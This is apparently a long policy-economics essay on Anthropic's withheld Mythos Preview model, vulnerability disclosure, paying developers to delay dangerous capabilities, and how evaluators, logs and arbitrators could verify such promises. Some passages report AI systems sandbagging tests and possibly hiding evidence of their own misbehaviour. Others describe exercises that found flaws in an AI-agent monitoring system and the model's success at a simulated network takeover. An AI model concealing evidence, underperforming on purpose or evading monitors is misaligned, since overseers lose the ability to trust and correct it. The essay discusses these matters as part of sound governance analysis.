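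These figures cover only flaws that were fixed and disclosed, so they would not show a growing backlog of unfixed ones. There is evidence of such a backlog in open-source software, which often relies on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total at 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers and 97 fixed. Many of these reports were recent, so the proportion fixed will probably rise.

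Mosk also can't tell whether users installed the patches. If a hospital waits three months to update its computers, faster discovery of flaws at Microsoft could harm it for a while, because attackers can learn about the flaws by studying the patches.

### Where outside researchers went

Independent researchers look for flaws in other companies' software, often for a reward called a bug bounty. After the launch, those outside the partner firms were competing with partner staff who could use Mythos Preview, which they didn't have themselves.

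Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working.

For researchers who had done most of their work on partners' code, the fall was small, at about one fewer flaw per person every two years. Their reports had already been falling slowly during 2025, so Glasswing may not explain the whole fall. Total outside reports to the partners tripled, mostly because of people with no credited flaws in 2024. Glasswing seems to have pushed some experienced specialists towards other companies' code, which may have benefited those companies, but it did not drive outsiders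 in general away from the partners. Mosk has no data on researchers' incomes, which may have fallen even for those who found as many flaws as before.

### Whether attacks fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the drop came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of publication.

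The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large firms outside China, so this is a smaller gain for defenders than it sounds. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws the partners disclosed each month within three months. With 13 partners each disclosing 29 flaws a month, that was 1.7% of the total. Adding 470 flaws that no attacker uses would reduce the share to about 0.8% without preventing any attacks.

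Mosk therefore calls the decline suggestive. Against the Chinese firms, the fall is statistically significant after one month but not after three, while against the large firms elsewhere, it is significant after three months but not after one. The counts are also small enough that a moderate rise or fall in attacks could have gone undetected.

The results are some evidence that publishing so many flaws did not set off a wave of attacks, but they don't show that Glasswing prevented any. Most of the exploits that attackers used between April and September probably predate the launch, so any preventive effect would take longer to appear.

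### Who gained and who went without

The partners gained most directly, but anyone who installed their patches also gained. A shopkeeper in Shanghai with a Windows computer benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw, even though no Chinese company could use the model.

Smaller firms were less likely to get access. A company whose software runs 200 clinics would reach far fewer people than the 100 million that Anthropic estimated for most of the partners it added in June, although an attack could be disastrous for those clinics. Access also gave partners that sell security products, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, a commercial advantage over competitors outside the programme. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

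All the launch partners had their headquarters in the United States. The June expansion helped other countries but left out China and Russia. Mosk likens the exclusion to an export control set by a private company. One security argument for it is that Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, so a Chinese firm with Mythos Preview might have regularly told its government about unpatched flaws.

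But the exclusion harms people outside China too. Most of the flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are in devices such as routers and cameras, which criminals infect and link into large networks. They can use these networks to attack targets anywhere, so Americans also benefit if a Chinese router maker finds its flaws before attackers do.

### Should the developer choose?

The case for a short list is fairly strong. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking or misusing the model. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 50 recipients, 18% with 200, and more than 99% with 5,000. It makes sense to begin with companies whose patches protect the most people.

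That doesn't settle who should write the list. Anthropic could write it quickly because it knew what Mythos Preview could do before anyone else did, and many partners had been using the model for weeks before the public announcement. Setting up an independent panel might have used up much of the head start.

Some of the companies Anthropic chose were also its commercial partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Any sensible panel would probably have picked them too, so their selection is not evidence of favouritism. But when Anthropic has to make a harder choice between similar candidates, such as two rival security companies, outsiders cannot tell whether its business interests affected the decision. In April, Anthropic published no detailed selection criteria and no way to appeal.

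Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work. Anthropic still decides who gets access, but applicants to the October programme can see the requirements and reapply seven days after a rejection. The US government takes part in the review for the top tier.

Another option is to share a model's results with more people without giving them direct access to it. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

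Price also matters less than it did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted customers now pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the newest version. That is about a third of the price set in April. A small firm that can afford this may still lack the staff to fix what the model finds.

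## Bargaining over safety claims that cannot be checked

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, most outsiders had to rely on the company's account of the danger. A government that wanted to pay a developer to hold back a model would have the same problem when deciding how much to pay, because the developer might be unable to prove the danger it described.

### Reasons to exaggerate in both directions

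A developer has a reason to overstate danger when it is rewarded for restraint, and to overstate safety when it is rewarded for release. The reward for restraint could be publicity, influence with officials or a payment for delay. Customers may also assume that a model too dangerous to sell must be very good.

One company can face both temptations within a few months. In April Anthropic warned of severe consequences if abilities like those of Mythos Preview spread to people who would not use them safely. In June it wanted to sell Fable 5 and pitched it as a safer version of Mythos, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Later that month OpenAI, which wanted a general release for GPT-5.6 Sol, said the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold.

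All these statements may be true, but each suited the company that made it, so a sensible listener would have discounted them somewhat either way.

### What an unproved danger is worth

Suppose a public agency faces $1 billion of harm if a developer releases a dangerous capability, and a one-year delay would prevent the harm. Several developers say they have such a capability. The agency can't check, but believes 20% of these claims are true. On average, a delay prevents $200 million of harm, so the agency will pay up to $200 million per delay. If its belief is accurate, four in five payments will go to developers that don't have the capability.

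The agency can still prevent more harm than it spends by paying every developer that makes the claim. If a year's delay costs each developer $121 million, as in the code-auditing example, paying 50 developers that amount costs $6.05 billion. If ten of the 50 are telling the truth, the payments prevent $10 billion of harm.

The money attracts more claims. If another 35 developers with harmless capabilities ask to be paid, only ten of the 85 claims, or 11.8%, are true. The agency will then pay at most $118 million, which is less than a delay costs, so no developer accepts, and the ten with dangerous capabilities release them. This happens whenever the agency thinks the probability that a claim is true is below 12.1%, the point at which the expected harm equals the cost of the delay.

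The outcome is even worse if the false claims come from developers with weaker products. A developer whose harmless model would earn only $30 million will accept $118 million to withhold it. The agency then pays 75 developers to withhold harmless models, while developers with powerful and dangerous models refuse the money.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes the same problem with used cars. In its example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers can't see a car's quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5, and a buyer values the average car at only 0.75. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining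 cars then withdraw them. The average car on offer is always worth only three quarters of its price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof concluded that dishonesty does harm beyond the money that cheated buyers lose, because it also drives out honest trade. For the agency, losing honest trade is the larger harm. Turning away a true claim leads to $1 billion of harm, while accepting a false one wastes $121 million.

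### How much words can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed person advising someone whose interests differ from their own. In the model, the adviser can only convey which of several broad ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two people's interests are, the more the adviser can convey.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and every level is equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions that match the true level. The developer wants them 10 points stricter, perhaps because they also hold back its competitors. If the regulator believed any exact number the developer reported, the developer would overstate the danger by 10 points.

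The developer can credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 30. The regulator then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 would like restrictions of 40, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers below 30 prefer 15 and those above 30 prefer 65, so they also tell the truth. If the developer wanted restrictions only 2 points stricter than the regulator did, it could credibly say which of five ranges the danger was in. If it wanted them 25 or more points stricter, the regulator would learn nothing from what it said.

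The agency that pays for delays is in this last position. Every developer wants to be paid, so they all claim that their capabilities are dangerous, whether or not they are.

Developers usually have something to lose by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models in which people can withhold facts but not lie, and models of cheap talk, in which they can lie freely. Most statements by AI companies fall in between. A company with public shareholders can face lawsuits for misleading them, and a laboratory whose warnings turn out to be unfounded will find it harder to get people to believe the next one. These risks discourage false statements about facts that will eventually come out, such as how many flaws a model found. They do less to discourage exaggerated forecasts of what would happen after a release, because nobody can test those forecasts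 if the developer withholds the model.

### When silence is bad news

In theory, disclosure works better for facts that a developer can prove. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explain why sellers tend to disclose such facts even when no law requires it.

Suppose five developers have certified test results showing that their safeguards block 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of requests for help with an attack. Customers assume that a developer that publishes no result has the average, 50%, so the developers with 90% and 70% publish theirs. The remaining three average 30%, so the developer with 50% publishes too. The last two then average 20%, so the developer with 30% also publishes. Only the developer with 10% stays silent, and customers can infer that its result is the worst.

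This argument depends on customers knowing that the developer has a result. If some developers never ran the test, a developer with a bad result can pretend that it didn't either. The argument also fails if a developer has a good reason for secrecy, as is often the case in cybersecurity, where publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

Anthropic had this problem in April. It described a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others, it published only cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from its descriptions of the flaws. Nobody can work out a description from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm from the matching hash that it was written by April. Until then, a sceptic can't tell from the hashes whether the flaws are serious or even real.

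The economist Kenneth Arrow described a related problem in 1962. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. A developer may therefore be least willing to show its most convincing evidence that a model is dangerous. If it shows a software company a flaw to prove the danger, the company can fix the flaw and decline to buy anything. A full demonstration of how the model works could also help others build a substitute.

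### What a test is worth

An independent test can make the agency's payments worthwhile again. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and harmless capabilities. It would flag nine of the ten true claims and four of the 40 false ones in the original 50. A flagged capability would have a 69% chance of being dangerous (9/13), so the agency would pay up to $692 million to delay its release. An unflagged capability would have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous (1/37), so the agency would pay at most $27 million.

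| | No test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the agency pays for | 50 | 13 |
| Cost at $121m each | $6.05bn | $1.57bn |
| Harm prevented | $10bn | $9bn |
| Net benefit | $3.95bn | $7.43bn |

The agency would gain even if each test cost it almost $70 million. The test also works after the 35 extra developers arrive, because a flagged claim is still 55% likely to be true.

A similar test could help developers that want to release a model. Suppose 95% of safety claims are true, the public would gain $40 million from having a model a year earlier, and an unsafe model would cause $1 billion in harm. Without the test, the expected harm from a release is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, so a cautious agency would block every model, including the safe ones. If the test finds no danger, the expected harm falls to about $6 million and the agency can allow the release.

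But a test is weaker evidence against a developer that overstates safety than against one that overstates danger, because capabilities are easier to hide than to fake. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume that capabilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited". Their theory is about AI systems that deliberately underperform, but a developer could do something similar by submitting a weakened version of its model. A developer can't make a weak model break into a well-designed test network. If developers could hide half of the dangerous capabilities that the test would otherwise catch, the expected harm after a clean result would be $31 million instead of $6 million.

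### Why honest parties can still fail to agree

Even if everyone agrees on how dangerous a capability is, the agency may not know what a delay would cost the developer, and the developer may not know how much the agency would pay. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this uncertainty alone can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. If each side knows only its own figure, and either figure could be the higher one, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that every such deal is made without an outside subsidy.

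Suppose the agency's benefit and the developer's cost are each equally likely to be any amount from zero to $200 million. The developer has a reason to overstate its cost, and the agency has a reason to understate its benefit. Even under the best possible bargaining rules, they reach a deal only if the benefit exceeds the cost by at least $50 million. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but the two sides lose only about 16% of the total gain because the failed deals are the least valuable ones.

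The theorem doesn't apply if both sides know that the benefit is greater than any plausible cost. After a positive test, the agency gains $692 million from a delay. If no developer's cost exceeds $200 million, the agency can offer every developer that amount and all will accept. It will pay most of them more than necessary, but it won't lose any deals.

### What the payment buys

Paying a developer to withhold a dangerous capability prevents nothing if the developer would have withheld it anyway. Buyers of carbon offsets call this problem additionality, because they want to pay only for emissions cuts that would not have happened otherwise. If half the developers with dangerous capabilities would have withheld them without payment, the agency's expected benefit falls from $200 million to $100 million. That is less than the $121 million it would pay, so it should not pay.

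Testing a model can't show whether the company would have withheld it without payment. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. If a government had then paid it to withhold the model, the money would probably have changed nothing, at least at first. But paying only companies that would otherwise release their models is unfair to careful companies, and it gives them a reason to announce launches they don't intend to carry out.

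Payments can also encourage developers to build new dangerous capabilities. If a dangerous capability costs $40 million to build and the agency pays $121 million to keep it off the market, a developer with no customers can make $81 million. Testing developers' claims strengthens this incentive, because a dishonest developer then has to build the capability instead of just claiming to have built it. Drug companies reportedly responded to reverse payments in a similar way, racing to be the first to get paid for staying out of a market.

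The agency could pay only for capabilities that existed before it announced the programme, but then it could not pay for later ones. It could also refuse to pay developers that created a danger on purpose, but intent would be hard to establish for general models, whose dangerous skills can be a by-product. According to Mosk, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit flaws, and these abilities came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

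A proposal to withhold a capability for money can be a threat. "We will wait a year if you cover our losses" and "we will release this unless you pay" may describe the same choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on whether it makes the other side better or worse off than it would be in the normal or morally expected course of events.

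If the developer would release the model even when payment was impossible, because it expects $121 million of sales, it is asking for compensation. It is making a threat if its only reason to release the model is to punish the agency for refusing to pay. The price can be a clue, since a demand for $121 million roughly matches the developer's loss, while a demand for $900 million has more to do with the harm the developer could cause. But a high price isn't proof of a threat, because sellers normally try to get more than their costs.

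If an agency is known never to pay, nobody has a reason to threaten it, but it also cannot buy delays that would be worth the money. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic set a price for using the model but did not ask anyone to pay for withholding it.

### Was the Mythos warning marketing?

David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of causing alarm. Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei came to Washington in April and basically said he had "created a cyber weapon called Mythos". O'Brien reported that some of Trump's allies also blamed Amodei and Anthropic for the need for closer government scrutiny. But Sacks conceded there was "some truth" to the warning, since the model did have advanced cyber capabilities.

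The critics had a reasonable case. Anthropic benefited from having people believe that it had built the world's best hacking model, and it was the main source of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects several findings in their favour:

- AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small public models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.
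- The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the AI tools they had already used.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and its release did not lead to a catastrophe.

AISLE's finding is weaker than it seems, because recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Curl was also an unusually hard test, since earlier tools had removed the easier flaws. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more serious, but GPT-5.5 refused risky requests from most customers, so its release doesn't show what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been available without safeguards.

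Anthropic's best argument is that much of its warning could be checked. It named specific flaws in well-known programs, and their maintainers fixed them. Anthropic researchers also gave a more precise reason for the restriction than a general fear of hacking. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Outsiders with access to the model could test that ability.

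*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also told it to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

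*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI later tested a newer version, which completed the attack in six out of ten attempts and was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated attack. Epoch AI thinks the two versions explain part of the dispute. Some people compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners had the stronger version. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the best models.

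| Measure | Mythos Preview, stronger version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step attack | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Score for building exploits, in US government tests cited by Mosk | 57.2 | 40.7 |
| Lead over the earlier trend, estimated by Epoch AI | 7 months (3 to 13) | 3 months (1 to 5) |

The ranges in the last row are 90% confidence intervals, and they overlap. Mythos Preview was nevertheless better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits on all three measures, so Anthropic's main claim was true.

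Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI counted serious flaws at 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 average in April and 262% more in May. But Glasswing's partners had up to $100 million in credits to spend on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much use. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered most. That can still save a security team a lot of work.

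None of these tests shows how much damage a general release would have caused. AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Epoch AI expects that if the model had been widely available, companies would have had to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. This forecast is plausible, but nobody could check it because Anthropic withheld the model.

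Mike Masnick (2026) of the technology blog Techdirt thought the truth probably lay between marketing hype and appropriate caution. That is about right for the warning as a whole, but it isn't a reason to doubt the exploits. A company can use a true warning as marketing. Anthropic's commercial interest was a good reason to ask for independent tests, but it mattered much less once the results were in.

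The government's later action against Fable 5 involved a different claim of danger. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed it had a factual basis. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose. His criticism concerned Fable 5, which Anthropic had put on general sale, so it is not evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview.

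### When a sacrifice is convincing

A developer that can't prove its claim can still make it more believable by giving something up. Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, studied such signals in the job market (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001). In his model, a degree can show employers that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able workers find it easier to complete. The signal works because it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is meant to show.

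Forgone revenue can work in the same way. Suppose a developer would earn $121 million by releasing its model. If the model is dangerous, the developer also expects to lose $80 million from lawsuits and departing customers after a release, so withholding it costs only $41 million. If the model is harmless, withholding it costs $121 million. A reputation for caution is worth $60 million in either case. A developer would therefore gain $19 million by withholding a dangerous model but lose $61 million by withholding a harmless one, so outsiders can believe a developer that withholds its model and says it is dangerous.

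Paying developers to withhold models can destroy this signal. If the agency covers the $121 million of lost revenue, developers with harmless models also gain by withholding them. In this example, any payment above $61 million has that effect. An agency that compensates developers in full therefore needs better tests than one that pays nothing.

Outsiders can't easily measure what Anthropic sacrificed in April. It gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, but this was a smaller sacrifice than it seemed if the company lacked the computers to serve the model to everyone. The $100 million of usage credits probably cost it less than $100 million, because a developer normally charges more for a model than it spends on running it. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, a definite cost but a small one for a company of its size.

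The warning may also have contributed to the government scrutiny that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June. Taking them offline was expensive, but the loss is evidence of sincerity only if Anthropic expected something like it in April, because a company that exaggerated without thinking about the consequences would have suffered the same loss.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Some of the signals it discusses have close equivalents for companies. A donation is a sunk cost, since the company can't get the money back whatever it does later. Lost sales are more like instalments, since they continue for as long as the company withholds the model. A public promise ties the company's hands, because breaking it would damage its reputation.

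Patell and Guest also explain why such signals can stop working. The gains from breaking a promise may grow much larger than the sacrifice that made it believable, so an aggressive country could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop. Intentions can also change, especially when new people take over. Both problems apply to companies. A developer that gives up $50 million of sales this year has not shown that it would give up $5 billion next year, when it may have different managers or more impatient shareholders.

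Even a very large sacrifice shows only that the developer believes its own warning. The developer could be wrong, as OpenAI may have been about GPT-2 in 2019.

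## Verification, adjudication and remedies

A developer that has promised to withhold a capability could secretly break the promise, perhaps by giving access to one extra customer or by using the model internally. The other party would have to discover the breach, prove it to somebody with the power to act, and get a remedy while it can still help.

### What the parties have to prove

| Claim | What the parties can show today | What they can't show |
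|---|---|---|
| The developer has the capability | A test in which the model performs the task | That a model which fails the test lacks the capability |
| Nobody outside the permitted group has used it | Account records and logs of recorded use | That nobody copied the weights or used the model without leaving a record |
| A promised safeguard works | How often it stopped a known set of attacks | That it will stop attacks nobody has tried |
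| The end condition has occurred | A date, a total of payments or the result of an agreed test | That a model meets a vague standard, such as "adequate" safety |

One successful demonstration is enough to prove that a capability exists, but to prove that something never happened, a developer would have to rule out every way it could have happened, including ways the auditor hasn't thought of.

Suppose a restricted model handles a million sessions in a year. An auditor checks 3,000 of them at random and finds that they all belonged to approved users. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the sessions were unauthorised, but that could still be almost 1,000 sessions. If only ten were unauthorised, the sample would have had a 3% chance of including any of them. Checking all million sessions would show whether any recorded use was unauthorised, but it would not detect a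 stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

If testers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. But at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

The parties also need to know that the model being tested is the one the contract covers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested running the test in a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets. The parties would then check that the weights match those the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist attacks by a well-resourced government.

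### Evaluators and secret evidence

Government institutes and independent evaluators can test a model without publishing details that would help attackers. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does this for several developers. Its access varies widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report when they reviewed part of it in October for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Either arrangement could satisfy a contract that promises only "independent review".

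The contract should also specify whether the evaluator is judging the developer's conclusion or the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but found the company's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". This review would have ended an exclusion period that depended on the evaluator accepting the conclusion, but not one that depended on it accepting the developer's argument.

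An evaluator that holds secrets is another target for theft. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and staff use codenames to discuss unreleased models. Even so, attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection in May. In its August security update, METR (2026) said it believed neither incident had exposed sensitive information, but called both near-misses.

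In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which he compared to that of the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

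Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR has no such financial stake, and its willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports is some evidence of independence. It is harder to show that an evaluator has enough authority, because one that upsets the company might not be invited back. A contract could help by requiring both parties to appoint the evaluator for a fixed term and treating any withdrawal of access as a breach.

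### Access logs and computing hardware

A log of who used a model and when is the obvious evidence that a developer has limited access to the permitted group. But the developer normally keeps this log itself, so it could alter the entries. Sending a cryptographic hash of each day's entries to an independent party would expose any later changes, but not sessions that the developer never recorded.

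Monitoring systems can also have flaws. In October 2026, METR reported that, in a three-week exercise, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March found several. METR has separately warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so a developer might unknowingly hand over an incomplete log.

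Monitoring the computers themselves would make the evidence less dependent on the developer's word. Scher and Thiergart assessed how soon various methods could be ready:

| Method | What it could help show | Readiness in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay in their data centre | Immediate, if inspectors can enter |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Claims about models, development practices and chip production | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |
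| Tight limits on data entering and leaving a group of chips | The chips are not part of a larger training run | Likely with minor changes to existing technology |
| A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip | The chip is doing the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Re-running part of the declared work | The developer's activity records are accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

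They concluded that the vast majority of the methods they considered would need years of research first. By late 2026, some of the least technical methods were in use. Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The two years allowed for the tamper-resistant processor have passed, but METR's work at Anthropic still relied on records and interviews.

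Scher and Thiergart also hoped that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day inspect a model without revealing its secrets. AI systems have since become much more capable, which makes this more plausible. But the inspecting AI might conceal misbehaviour, so there is reason not to rely on it alone.

These estimates concern treaties between countries, where a powerful government may try to cheat. A company can agree in a contract to much more intrusive checks. But hardware monitoring works best for checking promises not to train a large model, because training occupies many chips for a long time. Copying a finished model's weights uses almost no computing power, and running the model for one unauthorised customer may look like ordinary work.

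### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. It shows what an outsider can establish from evidence that the public may not see, though it didn't concern a withholding agreement.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the data, which included training metrics, the computing power used for each type of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future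 model.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither sought nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore depended on the accuracy of Anthropic's records and on what the company's staff chose to say.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could also share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included an analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration.

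METR's conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied only to well-specified tasks, a qualification missing from the summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The figures behind it vary considerably:

| Basis for the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
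|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If Anthropic had promised a partner that it would stop using its newest model for research once progress had doubled, each side could have cited one of these figures in its favour. Some of the evidence that might have settled the dispute was redacted.

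Relying on Anthropic's public statements would also have misled the partner. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it did not show how close the result was to 2.

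METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for the second judgement.

A contract partner could rely on METR having examined private data and controlled its own methods and conclusions, and would know where redactions mattered. But the partner could not repeat the analysis or tell whether fuller access would have changed the result. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists METR's lack of unrestricted access among the important limitations. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access,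 according to EconoTimes.

A partner that is paying for a promise could negotiate for more than the public gets, such as a confidential copy of the evidence. But if the partner is also a competitor, the developer will have good reason to refuse. The two sides could instead let the evaluator show the full evidence only to an adjudicator. METR filled part of an adjudicator's role in October 2025, when it compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report and found the company's redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

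### Who can decide a dispute

A court can order a developer to stop, and the state will enforce the order. But a judge decides on the evidence that the parties present, and may struggle with a technical question that the contract leaves vague. Litigation can also expose secrets, as when the 2019 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft became public as an exhibit in the case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. A judge can keep documents confidential, but the parties cannot be sure when they sign a contract that a judge will do so.

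The parties can choose a private adjudicator, called an arbitrator, with technical knowledge and hold the hearings in private. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. An arbitrator's powers depend largely on the contract, so it should explicitly allow the arbitrator to inspect confidential records and to order a halt before the final decision. An arbitrator normally can't give orders to a cloud company or website that never signed the agreement.

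An expert panel is best suited to a narrow technical question. If it is asked whether safeguards are "adequate", it has to invent a standard. The contract could instead specify a test in which an evaluator makes 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, using agreed methods, and the safeguards pass if no more than three succeed. The contract should identify the exact version of the model by a hash of its weights. The evaluator should keep the prompts secret until the test, so the developer can't train the safeguards to block only those prompts.

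The clause must also let either party start the process, which the announced terms for the AGI panel did not do. It must set a deadline for the decision, because otherwise whichever side benefits from the current situation can win by arguing about procedure.

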